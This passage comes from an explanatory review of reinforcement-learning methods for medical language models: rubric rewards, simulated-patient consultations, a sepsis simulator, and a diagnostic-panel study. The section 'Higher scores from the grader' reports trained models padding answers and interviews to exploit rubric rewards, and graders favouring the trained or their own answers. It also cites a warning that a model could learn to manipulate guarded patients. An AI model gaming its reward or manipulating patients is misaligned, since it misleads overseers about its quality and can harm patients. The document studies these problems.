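| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 52.4% | 52.9% |
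| Reinforcement learning on rubrics | 78.0% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, then merging | 84.9% | 63.4% |

Fine-tuning on the reference answers made the larger model much worse and the smaller one much better. The answers were short and typically named one action, whereas the rubrics gave points for many, so the larger model's completeness score fell from 58.7% to 17.8%. The smaller model had been so poor at producing a usable answer that even short examples helped.

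This is weak evidence against imitation in general. The examples came from a language model, not from physicians, and full-length answers might have taught the larger model to be thorough. Reinforcement learning also had the advantage of training on the same kind of score used in the comparison. Even so, it improved the larger model by less than three points. Most of that model's gain came from merging, which combines the trained model's weights with those of the original.

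The merged model also improved from 0.364 to 0.415 on HealthBench, a separate test in which physicians wrote the rubrics, so the improvement wasn't limited to the kind of rubrics it had trained on.

### Imitation at one remove

When physicians write the rubric, the model learns to meet their standards instead of repeating their decisions, which is still a form of imitation. Suppose the doctors of the 100 patients wrote a rubric that gave 10 points for recommending treatment A and subtracted 5 for recommending B. A model trained on it would always recommend A, even if B saved more lives, because the reward doesn't depend on survival.

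Physicians may nevertheless set higher standards than they meet in practice. A tired doctor can forget to ask which other drugs a patient takes, but will remember to include that question when writing a rubric. A rubric can also combine the knowledge of several specialists. A model can therefore outperform the physicians who wrote its rubric, much as a model that copies many doctors can outperform most of them.

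Judging an answer may also be easier than producing one. A doctor who would not have thought of a rare drug reaction can look it up once an answer suggests it, and check the dates in the patient's record. This helps reinforcement learning, because the model can generate many answers and the judge only has to recognise the good ones. If one attempt in five mentions the reaction, training can make the model mention it nearly every time.

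This works only for what a judge can check, such as whether the patient is allergic to a recommended drug. It doesn't help with questions that need a randomised trial, such as how much fluid to give in septic shock.

Rubrics are hard to check because reviewers can approve a plausible criterion more easily than they can notice a missing one. Nagar and colleagues asked four physicians to correct the rubrics. The two family doctors accepted 94% of the criteria and did not reword or add any in 1,360 decisions. The two orthopaedic surgeons accepted 83% and made some changes. The criteria may have been very good, or the family doctors may have been slow to question a list that looked reasonable.

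In most of these systems, a language model writes the individual answer keys rather than physicians doing so. It uses what it learned from text that physicians and others wrote, so any common misconception in that text can affect the question, the reference answer and the grade.

### Practising on simulated patients

A model has more to learn from a conversation than from a single answer because it has to decide what to ask. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on complete consultations with simulated patients. One language model wrote about 57,000 scenarios, each with a medical history, a personality and a correct diagnosis, and another played the patient.

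In one scenario, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips two weeks after starting lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling. If the model asks about her medicines, she mentions "a blood pressure pill", and she names it only if the model asks. At the end, the model submits a diagnosis, a plan and notes for a clinician.

A third language model grades the consultation against the scenario. The reward is

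3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 notes + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, so a consultation that scores 0.8 on every part totals 2.4. Recommending a harmful drug subtracts 3 points, which would bring that total to −0.6. Inventing part of the patient's history subtracts 2 points.

The model's advice never makes the simulated woman's lips better or worse. The model earns points for advising her to stop lisinopril because the grader marks that as the right plan. This reward is sensible for a well-understood drug reaction, but it can't show that an accepted treatment does harm.

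Liévin and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on 200 ordinary scenarios and 200 difficult ones, in which patients, for example, hid or played down important facts. Training raised the share of good diagnoses from 81% to 88% in the difficult scenarios. The share rose from 86.4% to 88.4% in the ordinary ones, a difference that chance could explain. The trained model missed warning signs in 31.5% of difficult scenarios, compared with 45.5% for the original. Both models underestimated the urgency in about 4% of difficult scenarios.

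Physicians then compared the two models' consultations in 97 clinician-designed scenarios without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and the original in 10.3%. The patients were still simulated, and the comparison included no consultations by physicians. On a separate test built from real patients' hospital records, diagnostic accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

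Liévin and colleagues also report that putting expertly chosen examples of good consultations into the original model's instructions didn't work as well as training. Adding examples is a light form of imitation, since it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning on thousands of physicians' consultations would be a stronger comparison.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, applied the same approach to a first psychiatric interview, where much of the evidence is what the patient is willing to say. The simulated patients' mood and openness change with each question, so a model that asks about suicide too abruptly may get a denial. The reward combines clinical quality with penalties for faults such as missing a warning sign or recommending a dangerous drug. A language model wrote the diagnoses and recommended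 treatments for the 48,243 training scenarios, and clinicians did not check them individually.

In a test with people, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, and each scenario was played once with the trained model and once with the original. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the written conversations. The trained model scored higher in 76.7% of the pairs. Graders judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the original. Treatment plans improved less. Graders judged them comprehensive and appropriate in 46.7% of interviews, compared with 26.7% for the original.

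Psychiatrists acted as the patients, and their answers make this better evidence than a conversation between two language models. But none of them took the recommended drugs or waited months to find out whether the plan worked.

### Higher scores from the grader

A model can exploit its reward by writing longer answers. Each criterion that an answer meets adds points, and an unnecessary sentence loses no points unless another criterion penalises it. CLR-voyance's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues attribute this length to the reward, which encouraged the model to list every clinical step.

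Doctors disagreed about whether the extra length is a fault, which a single rubric score does not show. In blind comparisons, the orthopaedic surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 86% of the time, and one explained that missing something is negligence. The family doctors preferred it 48% of the time. They wanted the answer first and objected to exhaustive testing when resources are limited.

Liévin and colleagues saw a similar tendency in conversation. Without a penalty for length, their model went through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of asking questions that would help it choose between diagnoses. Even after they added a penalty starting at 30 turns, consultations still tended to run close to the limit.

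The psychiatric model was also trained with such a penalty. Its interviews took a median of 16 turns with simulated patients, but 60 when psychiatrists played the patients and length was unlimited. The original model took 8 in both settings. Schmidgall and colleagues can't say how much of the increase came from having humans play the patients and how much from the different chat interface. Psychiatrists did not clearly grade the longer interviews higher. An interview of 60 turns could exhaust a distressed patient, and the simulation did not show that interviews would run that long.

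The grader's scores can also become biased towards the model trained on them. Schmidgall and colleagues measured the improvement from training in three ways on the same 60 scenarios. The last column gives the average improvement divided by its standard deviation across pairs of interviews.

| Who played the patient | Who graded | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 |
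| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 |
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |

The improvement shrank by two-thirds between the first row and the last. Noise in the psychiatrists' grades may explain some of this drop, since only one psychiatrist graded each conversation and a larger standard deviation lowers the figure. But the simulated tests also barely predicted which scenarios had improved most by the psychiatrists' grades (correlation 0.09).

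On a larger set of simulated interviews, the gain was 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grader came from the same model family as the grader used in training. It fell to 0.165 when a language model from another company did the grading. Even the smaller figure could be too high, because both graders may give higher scores to the same style.

Liévin and colleagues found the same kind of bias. The trained model's automatic score was higher than the original's by a median of 0.61 on a five-point scale in the 85 cases where physicians preferred the trained model, and by 0.31 in the 12 where they didn't. The grader therefore distinguished better consultations from worse ones to some extent, but its scores were biased toward the trained model.

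A more capable grader doesn't necessarily solve this. Nagar and colleagues asked five language models to make the same comparisons as physicians. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians least, and it chose its own answers every time it compared them with CLR-voyance's.

The evidence shows inflated scores, but in all three studies the human graders still preferred the trained models overall. If experts' ratings are a fair measure of benefit, this counts against reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, in which the true benefit falls below that of the existing policy. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to talk could learn manipulative ways of doing it, which their ratings might not detect.

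### A simulator learned from patients' records

A simulated patient can also respond to treatment. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, built one from the records of 20,092 intensive care stays for sepsis. They used four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, as in the AI Clinician. A neural network predicts 42 measurements at the next step from the patient's history and a proposed dose, and another part of the network predicts the patient's longer-term outcome.

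The language model proposes several doses, receives the simulator's prediction for each, and then chooses. Wu and colleagues first gave the simulator to three existing language models without any further training. They estimated the value of each policy from old records of 725 stays, using two of the methods for off-policy evaluation:

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted importance sampling |
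|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 6.13 | 6.59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with simulator | 7.61 | 6.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 8.17 | 9.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 |
| o3 alone | 8.32 | 9.17 |
| o3 with simulator | 8.78 | 9.98 |

The simulator halved the value of Gemini 3 Flash's policy according to one estimation method and increased it according to the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models can misread the predictions, for instance by choosing a dose that improves the next few measurements but leads to worse results in the longer term. The disagreement between the two methods is also a reason to distrust their estimates.

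They then trained a model called SepsisAgent in three stages. They first fine-tuned it to predict death and the need for vasopressors, and to recommend a dose. Next, they used behaviour cloning on examples in which GPT-4.1 had written out a series of proposals and predictions ending in the dose the doctors gave. Finally, they trained it on the simulator with GRPO, using the simulated patients' responses and outcomes. By off-policy estimates, the final policy outperformed every other method in the study, and it gave the fewest doses counted as unsafe.

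Training on simulated patients comes closer to outcome training than training on rubric grades does, because the simulator learned from what happened to real patients. It could in principle show that a dose doctors favour leads to worse results. But the model also learns the simulator's errors. Given one patient who had the outcome being predicted and one who didn't, the simulator assigns the higher risk to the first about 80% of the time. This figure measures how well it forecasts under the treatments doctors actually gave, and is little evidence of how well it forecasts under treatments they would not have given.

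Hidden confounding in the records also carries over to the simulated patients. If it made vasopressors look harmful, a language model that practised on a million simulated patients could learn to withhold vasopressors from some real patients who need them.

### Beating physicians at diagnosis

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's account of the study, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

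For an earlier version, described in 2025, Microsoft's researchers instructed an existing language model to act as a panel of five doctors, without training it further on patients' outcomes or anything else. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for mistakes. A separate program holds the case file and gives out a finding only on request. That version worked through 304 of the journal's cases. Liévin and colleagues list it among systems that rely on instructions and leave the language model's internal numbers unchanged.

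The result is strong evidence that a language model can find difficult diagnoses that most generalists miss. In a hospital, many of those generalists would have called a specialist, so the system's advantage over ordinary care is probably smaller than its advantage in the study. The patients' doctors had also finished treating them before the study began, so no answer in the study affected their care.

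The benefit of a better diagnosis depends on what it leads to. Among 100 of the hardest cases, the system would identify the disease in 47 more than the physicians would. If knowing the disease changed treatment for 20 of those 47 patients, and the change saved one in ten of them, two more patients would live. If the system also ordered riskier tests that killed one patient in 100, the net gain would fall to one life. If most of the 47 had diseases with no effective treatment, the better diagnoses might save no one, although patients and families may still value an answer.

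Diagnostic accuracy also counts every miss equally, whether the disease is incurable or treatable with a week of antibiotics. Physicians who got 36 cases right could save more patients than a system that got 83 right, if their 36 included more of the treatable diseases. There is no sign that this happened, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.
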